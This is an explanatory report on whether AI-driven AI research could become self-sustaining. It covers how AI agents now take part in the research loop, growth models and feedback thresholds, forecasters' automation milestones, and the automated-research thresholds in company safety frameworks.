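# Which capabilities would make AI self-improvement self-sustaining

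## How AI research is done and where AI does the work

AI self-improvement is the use of AI systems to develop better AI systems. It is already routine at the leading AI companies, where AI agents (language models that can run code, use tools and work for hours on their own) write most of the software behind each new model and carry out many of the experiments. People still decide most of what the agents work on. Researchers disagree about whether this could become self-sustaining, with AI progress continuing to speed up even if human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stayed constant.

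METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the twelve months before. It also found that AI's own contribution is probably the main reason the faster pace has lasted. This account of the findings relies on Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems; Cotra works there but had no part in the assessment. Outsiders cannot retrace the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The doubled pace also doesn't show whether the acceleration could sustain itself, since AI companies have been adding people and chips all along. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham,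 Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that staff at the frontier companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and that the number of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year.

### Origins of the question

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". That conclusion is less certain than Good claimed, because a machine that can design its successor might still find each improvement harder than the last, or run short of something that intelligence alone does not supply, such as computing power. Cunningham and colleagues raise both objections, and most of the modern debate is about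 how much they matter.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, extended Good's argument in essays from 2001 and 2008 and popularised the name "recursive self-improvement" (RSI). *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) recounts that Yudkowsky's version starts from a "seed AI", a first system that can improve itself and whose improved version can do the same.

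By 2026 the idea had moved from essays into company plans. OpenAI aims to build a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of company researchers, officials and academics. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60% (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites several doubters, including Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, who pointed to "data and compute bottlenecks". Others stress the gap between agents that carry out engineers' requests and agents that manage the whole effort.

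Good's machine surpassed people at everything. The current dispute is about which narrower set of abilities AI would need to take over its own development, and it is hard to follow without knowing roughly what AI researchers do.

### One idea's way through the research loop

AI research repeats a cycle called the research loop: choosing an idea, designing an experiment, coding, running, debugging, interpreting, and building the result into the next model. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, Dean Ball describes this work as a grinding pursuit of small gains far more often than a search for new paradigms. The gains come from adjustments to a model's architecture, cleaner training data, or better software for running the chips.

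One kind of AI research is testing changes to a training recipe. A language model learns by predicting the next word across a large body of text, with a small correction to its internal numbers after each error. The recipe sets which text the model sees, in what order, and how large the corrections are. A researcher might suspect that a model would learn more from the same amount of computation if the hardest scientific and mathematical text came near the end of training instead of being spread throughout.

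Choosing which idea on a team's list to pursue is still mainly a human job. It uses almost no computing power but a lot of experienced people's time. Ball describes how a researcher may spend months refining a thesis, recruiting colleagues to it and persuading managers to set chips aside for it. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's mid-2026 account of how the company uses its own models, reports that Claude still falls well short of people at choosing goals.

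The next step is to design the experiment. A fair test compares two sets of small models that are identical except for the order of their training text. The test also needs models of several sizes, to show whether the benefit grows or shrinks as models get bigger, and repeated runs, to avoid mistaking luck for a gain. People and AI share this step. Toner and colleagues classify design and choosing ideas as work for research scientists, and coding and running experiments as work for research engineers. But this division is changing, and an engineer at Anthropic can now give Claude a loosely described problem and let it choose the method.

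AI does most of the coding. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. For the recipe change, an agent would write the program that sorts text by difficulty and alter the training software to match. One accomplished researcher at the workshop that Toner and colleagues convened said that, with AI, well-chosen tasks take 30 minutes instead of hours. Someone then has to check the result. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they are merged, but human review had already become the new bottleneck there, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

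Running an experiment takes chips and time, and writing the code faster does not shorten the run. An AI agent can start runs, monitor them overnight and restart any that fail, but the models still have to train. Computing power used to test ideas, rather than to train the final model, is called experiment compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar. These figures cover only compute, so they do not show what share of total research spending, including salaries, goes to experiments.

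Some runs crash. Others finish with errors that are easy to miss, which is worse. For instance, the "hard" text might turn out to contain the questions the team uses to test the models. Engineers used to spend days debugging, and AI now does much of that work. In one case Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. In about two hours, Claude traced the fault to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix, which would have taken a person two or three days. Anthropic chose this case as an illustration, so it shows that such a result is possible but not how often it happens.

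Then someone must interpret the results. Suppose the new ordering lets the smallest models reach their usual level with 30% less computation, and the largest test models with 20% less. The gain may level off there, or it may keep shrinking and disappear at full size. Another round of larger tests would help, but it would use chips that other projects could use. Interpreting results takes human judgement and very little compute, but a wrong interpretation wastes the compute used afterwards. According to Anthropic, people are still better than AI at knowing which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end.

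Last, the team builds the change into the next model, together with dozens of others that may interfere with it. The final training run is the most expensive single step and can occupy a large cluster for months, so people decide what goes in. A change that works in small models may not work in a large one. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that a team of Claude agents had made striking progress on a research problem using small models, but the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. AI helps at this stage too, by filtering training data, grading answers and building practice tasks. An employee of a frontier company told the workshop about using internal tools to generate about a thousand such practice environments. Once the new model works, researchers usually start using it before the public can, so they begin the next round of research with a better assistant.

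AI has therefore cut human time far more in the middle of the loop than at its two ends, and researchers still have to wait for chips. So labour uplift, meaning how many times faster researchers get their own work done with AI than without it, overstates how much AI speeds up research as a whole. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff at Anthropic, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as without AI, though the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Cotra writes that by November staff were informally reporting an uplift of about twelve times.

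Cotra converts such figures with a simple model in which labour and experiment compute matter equally, so that the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of each:

rate of discovery ∝ √labour × √experiment compute

If labour and compute are assumed to have equal weight, and the number of chips stays the same, a fourfold labour uplift doubles the rate of discovery and a ninefold uplift triples it. Economists have tried to estimate how far extra labour can make up for scarce experiment compute, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive.

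### Measuring progress

The saving from the reordered text can be measured as a gain in algorithmic efficiency, as can every such improvement. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute (the amount of calculation that goes into training the model itself) needed to reach a given level of capability. If the old recipe needed 100 units of training compute to reach some level and the new one needs 80, algorithmic efficiency has risen by a factor of 100/80, or 1.25. Over several years, these small factors multiply into large ones. Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Other estimates, some of which cover more than the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, range from threefold to tenfold a year.

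Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If the company trains its next model with 400 units and the new recipe, effective compute is 400 × 1.25 = 500 units, so the old recipe would have needed 500 units to produce an equally good model. This calculation excludes the tests that led to the recipe, which count as experiment compute. At OpenAI's estimated ratio for 2024, a company that uses 400 units for a final run uses about 3,600 for experiments on all its ideas.

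To say how much better the new model is, researchers often use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale from the research group Epoch AI that merges results from many benchmarks, or standard tests. The index rises by roughly equal steps each time effective compute multiplies by the same factor. From Epoch's data, Cunningham and colleagues take a value that amounts to

change in ECI ≈ 6.5 × ln(new effective compute ÷ old effective compute)

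or about 15 points for every tenfold increase. The step from 100 units to 500 is then worth about 10.5 points. Quadrupling the training compute accounts for 9 of them and the better recipe for 1.5. A single good idea moves the index very little, and companies need a steady stream of them.

In the formula, a gain in efficiency is interchangeable with extra chips. This holds only if an improvement helps small and large models equally, and some evidence suggests it does not. One set of estimates has algorithmic efficiency growing about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for frontier models. A second common measure, which does not use compute, is a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in human expert time, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

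### Five candidate thresholds

A candidate threshold is an ability proposed as the one whose arrival would make AI self-improvement self-sustaining. There are five main ones.

- Superhuman coding is the ability to write and maintain research software better, faster and more cheaply than the best human engineers.
- An AI system capable of autonomous experimentation could take a stated idea through design, running and debugging to a sound result with nobody stepping in.
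- Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments to run and judging what their results mean, measured by progress per unit of experiment compute.
- Reliability over weeks means keeping a long project on course, and catching mistakes before they pile up, for as long as real research projects last.
- With self-verification, a system could check its own work and produce its own training signal where no answer key exists.

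Coding, experimentation and taste each belong to particular steps of the research loop, while reliability and self-verification matter at every step. One question is which of these five abilities, if AI had it tomorrow, would remove the need for ever more people and chips. Another is whether gaining that ability would be a threshold at all. Ball expects that the automation of AI research will not happen in one recognisable event, and considers it in some sense already under way. If so, the five abilities may arrive piecemeal, each speeding up research a little, with no single one making self-improvement self-sustaining.

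## What "self-sustaining" means

Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps getting faster while all outside inputs, such as staff and chips, are held constant. This condition is needed because a company that triples its staff and chips every year will probably discover more each year even if AI does none of the research.

"Faster" here means a rising percentage growth rate. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every year, each gain is larger in absolute terms, but the growth rate stays the same. Progress accelerates if the first doubling takes a year, the second ten months and the third eight. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), steady growth in efficiency adds the same number of points each year, or about seven if efficiency triples annually (6.5 × ln 3, from a formula based on Epoch's data). Self-sustaining acceleration would mean a gain of seven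 points one year, then perhaps nine, then twelve, from better algorithms alone.

This is a much stricter standard than a feedback loop, which exists wherever a technology's output helps improve it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives computer chips as an older example, since better chips run better chip-design tools. Yet Bloom and colleagues (2020), cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that semiconductor companies have needed ever more research just to keep improving chips at a steady rate.

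AI research is fully automated when removing all human researchers would barely slow progress. This also differs from self-sustaining improvement, because AI could do the research without humans while each improvement still takes longer than the last.

The term "intelligence explosion" has no settled meaning. Cunningham and colleagues use it only for capabilities that reach infinity in a finite time. Forethought's March 2025 report *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses it for extremely fast progress that comes from AI improving AI. Acceleration can be self-sustaining even if capabilities never reach infinity.

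### Ideas that get harder to find

The derivation starts with a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it relates the rate of discovery, meaning how much researchers add to algorithmic efficiency in a given period, to two things:

rate of discovery = L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and A is the current level of algorithmic efficiency. The exponent λ is usually no more than one, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β is positive if ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

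With labour held constant, a 1% rise in efficiency (A) changes the rate of discovery by (1 − β)%. The quantity 1 − β is the model's feedback strength. If β is 0.5, a 1% rise in efficiency raises the rate of discovery by 0.5%. Discovery speeds up, but proportionally less than efficiency rises, so the percentage growth rate of efficiency falls. The table below shows how long successive doublings of efficiency take at three values of feedback strength, if the first takes 12 months and nobody adds labour or chips.

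| Feedback strength | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months | 48 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3 months |

If the direct effect of existing ideas on new ones is below one, progress continues but its growth rate gradually falls toward zero. At exactly one, growth is steady and exponential, and above one, each doubling is quicker than the last. Studies of past progress in software and AI algorithms put the effect below one, so Jones's model gives no self-sustaining acceleration without a second path.

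### Adding AI to the model

AI that helps with research supplies that path. Higher algorithmic efficiency produces a more capable model from the same training compute, and the more capable model helps researchers find the next improvement. The strength of this path is the product of the elasticities along it, and the total is the sum over both paths:

feedback strength = direct effect of efficiency on discovery + (effect of capability on discovery × effect of efficiency on capability)

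Suppose the direct effect is 0.5, as in the first row of the table. Suppose also that a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 2%, and each 1% gain in capability raises the rate of discovery by 0.3%. The new path adds 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, which brings the total to 1.1, so the acceleration sustains itself.

Nobody has measured the effect of capability on discovery directly. Cunningham and colleagues get round this by assuming that human researchers, AI researchers and experiment compute combine into a single quantity, research effort, and that discovery depends only on the total. Under that assumption, the historical record of what people achieved with more effort is also a guide to what AI would achieve. The path now runs from efficiency to capability, from capability to research effort, and from effort to discovery, and the condition becomes:

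direct effect + (effort → discovery) × (capability → effort) × (efficiency → capability) > 1

Subtracting the direct effect from both sides and dividing by what is left on the right, which is 1 minus the direct effect, gives three factors whose product must exceed one:

return to research × response of effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The return to research is the effect of effort on discovery divided by one minus the direct effect of existing ideas on discovery. Jones writes this as λ/β, where λ is the effect of extra effort and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. The formula applies only if the direct effect is below one. If it were above one, existing ideas would generate new ones fast enough to sustain acceleration without AI.

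Two growth rates are enough to estimate this first factor, the return to research. If algorithmic efficiency has grown at a steady rate, growth in research effort must have just offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas, so the return equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this inference from past growth conventional. Forethought used it in 2025 and concluded that the return was probably above one, because AI software had improved faster than the number of human researchers had grown.

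The same formula shows why full automation is not sufficient. In the simplest model of a fully automated company, 10% more algorithmic efficiency lets the company run 10% more AI researchers on the same chips. The second and third factors then multiply to one, so whether progress speeds up depends only on the return to research. Progress accelerates if that return is 1.2 but slows down if it is 0.7, even though AI does all the work in both cases.

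This simple model treats better AI as a larger workforce. Ord (2026) remarks in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this makes it a model of a labour explosion and leaves out any gain in intelligence. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) raises a related objection. If enough weak researchers always add up to one strong one, then some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. That seems implausible. The paper instead separates the share of research tasks that AI can perform from how much research it produces per unit of compute on those tasks. Extra copies of a system raise the total output on tasks it can already do but don't help with tasks it cannot do.

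### A rough calibration

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the values in the three-factor condition. To calculate the return to research, they use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Staff and chips have each grown roughly threefold a year, so research effort has too, and the return is ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1. Because staff and chips grew at similar rates, the result hardly depends on how much weight each gets.

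The third factor, the response of capability to efficiency, is the 6.5 from the ECI formula, because Cunningham and colleagues define capability as e^ECI, so that each additional point multiplies it by the same amount. The condition is then

1 × response of effort to capability × 6.5 > 1

and the middle factor must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. In other words, one extra ECI point must raise research effort by at least 15%. (That is a continuously compounded rate, and over a whole point it comes to nearer 17%.) Gaining one point takes about that much more algorithmic efficiency, so a point that returns less in research effort does not pay for the next one. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. By this calculation, Anthropic would have met the condition if replacing the older model with the newer one had made its research 15% more productive.

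To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues start in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Estimates of how much AI helped engineers at that time did not clearly differ from zero. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet, and staff in Anthropic's March 2026 poll reported a labour uplift of about fourfold. A fourfold gain over 16 points is ln 4 ÷ 16 = 0.087, or about 9% per point. Multiplying the three factors then gives about 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires. Research effort would have had to rise almost twelvefold over the same 16 points to meet the condition.

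Some of the assumptions make 9% look too high. The fourfold figure is self-reported and measures labour, which is only one part of research effort. Under Cotra's conversion, it amounts to a doubling of effort, or about 4% per point. The staff were also describing Claude Mythos Preview, but the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

However, the 9% could understate the current effect, because it is an average over more than a year and the condition depends on the effect of the next point. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent figure would be 17%, just above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is rising, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

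The threshold is at least as uncertain as the 9%. If we use the tenfold estimate of yearly efficiency growth instead of the threefold one, the return to research rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so the 9% would be enough. With the 1.5-fold growth estimated for small models, the threshold is above 40%. The return to research also assumes that growth has been steady, which may no longer be true. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year while efficiency is not, the return is below one and the threshold is higher.

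The figure of 6.5 depends on efficiency and training compute being interchangeable. Cunningham and colleagues also consider an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only if there is enough training compute to exploit them. In that case, capability stops rising if the company stops adding chips, however much the algorithms improve. But they give a reason to doubt that the situation is this bad. Researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because companies kept making their runs larger. With a fixed supply of chips, researchers would have a strong reason to look for methods that work well at the scale those chips allow.

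Plausible inputs therefore give a threshold from 7% to over 40%, with the observed figure between 4% and 17%. The calibration is more useful as a list of what companies would need to measure than as evidence that acceleration is not yet self-sustaining.

### Burtsev's reproduction number

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reached a similar condition independently, with a model that also includes the time an improvement takes to come back as better AI assistance. Its central quantity resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic, the average number of people whom each infected person infects:

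reproduction number = (share of gain that survives × gain) ÷ rate at which research gets harder

The gain is how much a small improvement in AI's research ability would raise later research productivity if nothing were lost along the way. Some is always lost, because an AI system's proposed change may fail evaluation, wait months for chips, or never make it into the next model. The surviving share is the fraction that gets through. Suppose an improvement could make later research 6% more productive, half of that survives, and the same advance makes further progress 2% harder. The reproduction number is then 0.5 × 6 ÷ 2 = 1.5, or 0.75 if only a quarter survives.

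If a lucky discovery puts a company slightly ahead of its expected path, the lead grows with each development cycle when the number is above one and shrinks when it is below one. Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, so a number above one also means that the percentage growth rate rises with capability, if we hold baseline research productivity constant and ignore the delay. This is essentially Cunningham and colleagues' condition. A high surviving share does not require removing people from the process. A company where people review AI's work quickly and well can have a higher share than one with more autonomous agents whose results rarely reach the next model.

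Progress can be fast even when the ratio is below one. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of improvement, but it also uses up the easy improvements twice as fast, so the ratio stays the same. More money and chips can also speed up progress without changing whether gains amplify themselves.

Burtsev illustrates this with simulations in which capability runs from 0 (today) to 1 (the most that current methods allow). Burtsev sets artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across economically or scientifically important tasks, at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. The surviving share starts at half and rises with capability, and an improvement takes six months to feed back. Only the gain differs between scenarios. The peak reproduction numbers below follow from Burtsev's formula.

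| Scenario in Burtsev's model | Gain | Peak reproduction number | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24 | 96 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| Weakly above threshold | 3 | 1.1 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| Temporary takeoff | 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

In the smooth-scaling scenario, the number never comes close to one, yet feedback still makes superintelligence arrive 22 years earlier. The table shows how the timing changes with the gain when everything else is held fixed. Its years are not forecasts, because Burtsev took the 24-year baseline from surveys of experts, and there is not yet enough data to determine precisely the gain or how quickly research gets harder.

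A company could also pass the threshold without noticing. A lead's growth rate rises smoothly from zero as the reproduction number passes one, so growth is very slow at first. Suppose research is getting harder fast enough to cut the yield of unaided work by nearly two-thirds a year, and an improvement takes six months to feed back into research. With a reproduction number of 1.1, a small lead would take almost eleven years to double. Over a year or two, nobody could tell this apart from ordinary progress.

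The delay also limits how fast a lead can grow. In each cycle, the lead can multiply by at most the reproduction number, however many researchers and chips the company has. With a reproduction number of 2 and a six-month cycle, the lead can at most double every six months. To go faster, the company must shorten the cycle or get more out of each improvement.

The reproduction number depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Two companies might each have a reproduction number of 0.7. If discoveries passing between them through published papers, shared software or departing staff add 0.4 to each, the pair together have a number of 1.1. A whole industry can be above the threshold while every company in it is below, because advances made elsewhere are an outside input for one company but part of the feedback for the industry.

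### Bostrom's crossover

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed an older and better-known dividing line in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined "crossover" as the point beyond which a system's further improvement is "mainly driven by the system's own actions" rather than by the work of others. The definition appears in *Superintelligence 6*, a post for an online reading group on the book.

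Crossover depends on AI's share of the work, while self-sustaining acceleration depends on how much each advance helps with the next, so either can occur without the other. A company whose AI does 90% of the research is past crossover, but if the three factors multiply to 0.6, its progress will slow as soon as it stops adding people and chips. Conversely, if the return to research is 3, the other two factors need to multiply to only a little over a third, so acceleration could sustain itself while people still did most of the work.

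The *Superintelligence 6* post made a more practical criticism, that Bostrom gave no quantitative sense of where crossover lies. Bostrom had argued that a promising project would attract enough interest to grow until it drove most of its own improvement. But the post pointed out that projects often attract more interest without coming to rival the rest of the world as a source of useful ideas. The elasticity condition at least uses quantities that are measurable in principle.

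### Why infinity is a separate question

In the last row of the table of doubling times, each doubling takes about 30% less time than the one before, so even infinitely many doublings would take a total of roughly 41 months. Models like this have a "singularity", a date at which the curve becomes vertical. Ord suspects that no one in the field expects real capabilities to become infinite, and treats the singularity as a sign that the model must break down before that date.

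Even in theory, acceleration need not lead to a singularity. If the rate of discovery is proportional to A × log A, feedback strength is always slightly above one and efficiency grows faster than any exponential, but it stays finite at every date.

Ord's main argument is about generation time, his term for how long one pass around the feedback loop takes. In the equations behind the doubling times, each improvement helps with the next one instantly, but a company has to train and test a new model before it can help. If every generation takes at least a month, only finitely many generations fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so a singularity is impossible, however large the improvements become. For a singularity to happen, generation times would have to shrink toward zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite time.

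A 1985 idea from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff meets this requirement. Suppose AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of computers, and then run on those faster computers. The next doubling takes them one year, the one after that six months, and after four years in total computing speed is infinite. This result requires the time per doubling to shrink towards zero, which Ord considers very unlikely in practice because training models and building chips take some minimum time.

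He sketches a more plausible course of events. Growth is first exponential at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the process, the loop gets shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once the loop cannot get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much faster rate, then levels off as capabilities approach some ceiling. In this sequence the acceleration ends well before progress does, and the world might change most during the fast, steady phase in between.

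Whether growth counts as accelerating also depends on the scale. Chess programs have improved at a roughly constant rate in Elo points, the standard rating of playing strength. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. The ECI has the same problem, and any claim that AI progress is accelerating has to specify the measure.

### Crossing the threshold for a while

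The elasticities in Cunningham and colleagues' condition can change as AI improves, so feedback strength may rise above one and then fall back. They call this a growth spurt if it ends because a part of the process that AI does not improve becomes the limiting factor.

In Burtsev's simulations, self-sustaining improvement can also end because research gets harder as the possibilities of current methods run out. In the "weakly above threshold" scenario, the reproduction number starts at 0.75, passes one at a capability of about 0.11, and drops below it again at about 0.30, well short of AGI. The capability gained during that short period remains, and AGI arrives 11 years earlier in the simulation than it does without feedback. A new architecture or training method could then open up more possibilities and push the number above one again, so there might be several self-sustaining periods with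 slower progress between them.

Ord concludes that one cannot tell from returns over a limited period whether a process will go on to explode, because that depends on the returns at levels of capability nobody has reached.

### Revenue that buys more chips

This section has so far treated the supply of chips as fixed. But AI companies sell their models and spend the income on more computing power, which helps them build better models. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a second feedback loop, alongside the one in which AI improves research. In the paper's model, growth keeps speeding up if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

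Adding this economic feedback changes the condition from one product to a sum of the three-factor product and a term for each route by which money returns as capability. One route pays for experiment compute and for running AI researchers, which speed up discovery. Another pays for training compute and data, which raise capability even if nobody finds a better algorithm. Neither loop has to be strong enough alone. At the calibrated values, the first loop supplies 0.56, so the economic routes would have to supply at least the remaining 0.44. In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors produced a singularity within six years. Their equations allow improvements to feed back without a minimum delay, so Ord's objection applies to the singularity but not to the rapid growth before it.

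The economic feedback clearly exists today for AI companies. Revenue at the leading ones is growing about threefold a year, although investors still provide most of the money they spend. There is much less sign of the feedback across the whole economy. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

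Economic feedback is also slower than research feedback. A better training recipe can go into the next model within months, while a data centre needs land, power and local consent. At least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because residents opposed them.

Acceleration that relied on this second loop would not be self-sustaining as defined at the start, because it would stop if the supply of chips stopped growing. The company would still need more computing power every year, but earnings from AI would pay for it.

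## Milestones defined by what AI could replace

Forecasters and AI companies usually define the point at which AI development changes character by a level of ability, described in terms of the people whose work AI could take over. They seldom use feedback strength. Definitions based on ability don't require estimates of elasticities, which is useful because plausible inputs give very different values for the feedback threshold. But forecasters define "full automation of AI research" differently, so one forecaster's version may arrive years before another's.

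### The AI Futures Project's ladder

The *AI Futures Model* (2025) has the most detailed set of milestones. It is a computer simulation of AI progress up to superintelligence, built by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the April 2025 scenario AI 2027. The simulation needs an exact condition for each stage, and each condition concerns what a system could do if it were placed in the world of late 2025.

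| Milestone | Condition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | AI coders without people get as much done as human coders without AI, using 5% of the company's compute |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | An Automated Coder that also chooses and interprets experiments as well as a staff whose every member matches the company's best researcher, using 1% of its compute |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Its lead over the company's best researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the median one |
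| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial Superintelligence | Its lead over the best people is twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

Once AI passes the Automated Coder milestone, a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. It might still have good reason to keep the engineers, because people and AI together may outperform either alone. The milestone's limits on compute exclude systems that could do the work but would cost too much to run.

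The project measures the "twice the lead" conditions in standard deviations. If a company's best researcher is three standard deviations above the median, a Superintelligent AI Researcher has to be nine above it. The last two milestones go beyond AI research. A Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, though not all of them at once, given three months to prepare and a large technology company's resources. The project calls its conversion from research ability to general ability very rough.

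### Cotra's dismissal test

Cotra defines AI research as fully automated once dismissing all technical staff at the leading AI company would slow its progress on relevant benchmarks by less than 25%. In a post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she calls the 25% threshold arbitrary and describes three milestones on the same scale.

AI reaches adequacy when it could make any progress at all without people. It has not done so in any major sector of the economy. If people stopped doing farm work, for example, tractors and harvesters would stand idle and output would fall to zero. AI reaches parity when removing it would slow progress more than removing the people would. It reaches supremacy when progress would speed up without people. This has already happened in chess, where a person helping a program can at best defer to it on every move. Cotra places her 25% test somewhat beyond parity.

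She thinks AI research has probably not reached adequacy. Left alone, today's agents would likely get stuck, and progress would stop within weeks. But she would not be shocked to learn that they had already reached it. The milestone would be easy to miss, because no company would hand its research to systems that could barely do it.

### What the companies say they are building

Anthropic describes the end point of recursive self-improvement as a system that could autonomously design its own successor. It compares the remaining progress to an employee's career, in which junior staff carry out tasks that others specify, more experienced staff work out how to reach a given goal, and the most senior staff decide which problems deserve attention. AIWS Lumina Lab's discussion paper *When Intelligence Builds Itself* paraphrases Anthropic's definition as systems that design, build and train their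 successors "with little human input", but does not specify how much input counts as little.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the term more broadly, for any process in which AI helps with its own research and development, so that better systems help more. This definition includes full autonomy as a special case.

OpenAI has set itself two goals with dates. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, chief executive Sam Altman said in an October 2025 livestream that it was plausible OpenAI would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, that it had reached the first goal. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that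 would take a skilled researcher a few days. It defines the full researcher more loosely, as a system that can advance research on deep learning and alignment under human supervision.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. OpenAI's own data support that reading, since more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. People also still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. The intern goal allows this involvement because its definition includes human direction.

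In September 2026, researchers in China proposed a five-level scale. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* reports that people lead development at the lower levels and AI directs more of it at the higher ones. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper on robot skills, attributes the scale to Duan and colleagues and summarises it as running from executing improvements to improving the improvement process. The paper places its method at the first three levels, although the method improves a library of skills and leaves the underlying AI model unchanged. A system's level therefore indicates which parts of the process AI carries out, but not how much one improvement helps with the next.

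*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) instead grades the evidence for self-improvement and treats human involvement separately. Its highest grade requires researchers to show, under controlled conditions, that a system learns better after revising its own method of improvement. This test comes closer to measuring feedback, but a system could pass it and still gain less from each revision than from the one before.

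### Thresholds in the safety frameworks

Anthropic and OpenAI have written milestones of this kind into their safety frameworks, which set out the precautions each company will take as its models become more capable. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, gives two ways to meet its threshold for automated AI research. The first is that Anthropic's models could "fully substitute" for all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress for reasons that probably relate to automation.

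For dramatic acceleration, Anthropic must observe or expect a doubling in the rate at which capabilities improve. The doubling is measured against both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it saw, over at least three model generations, before AI contributed much to research. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

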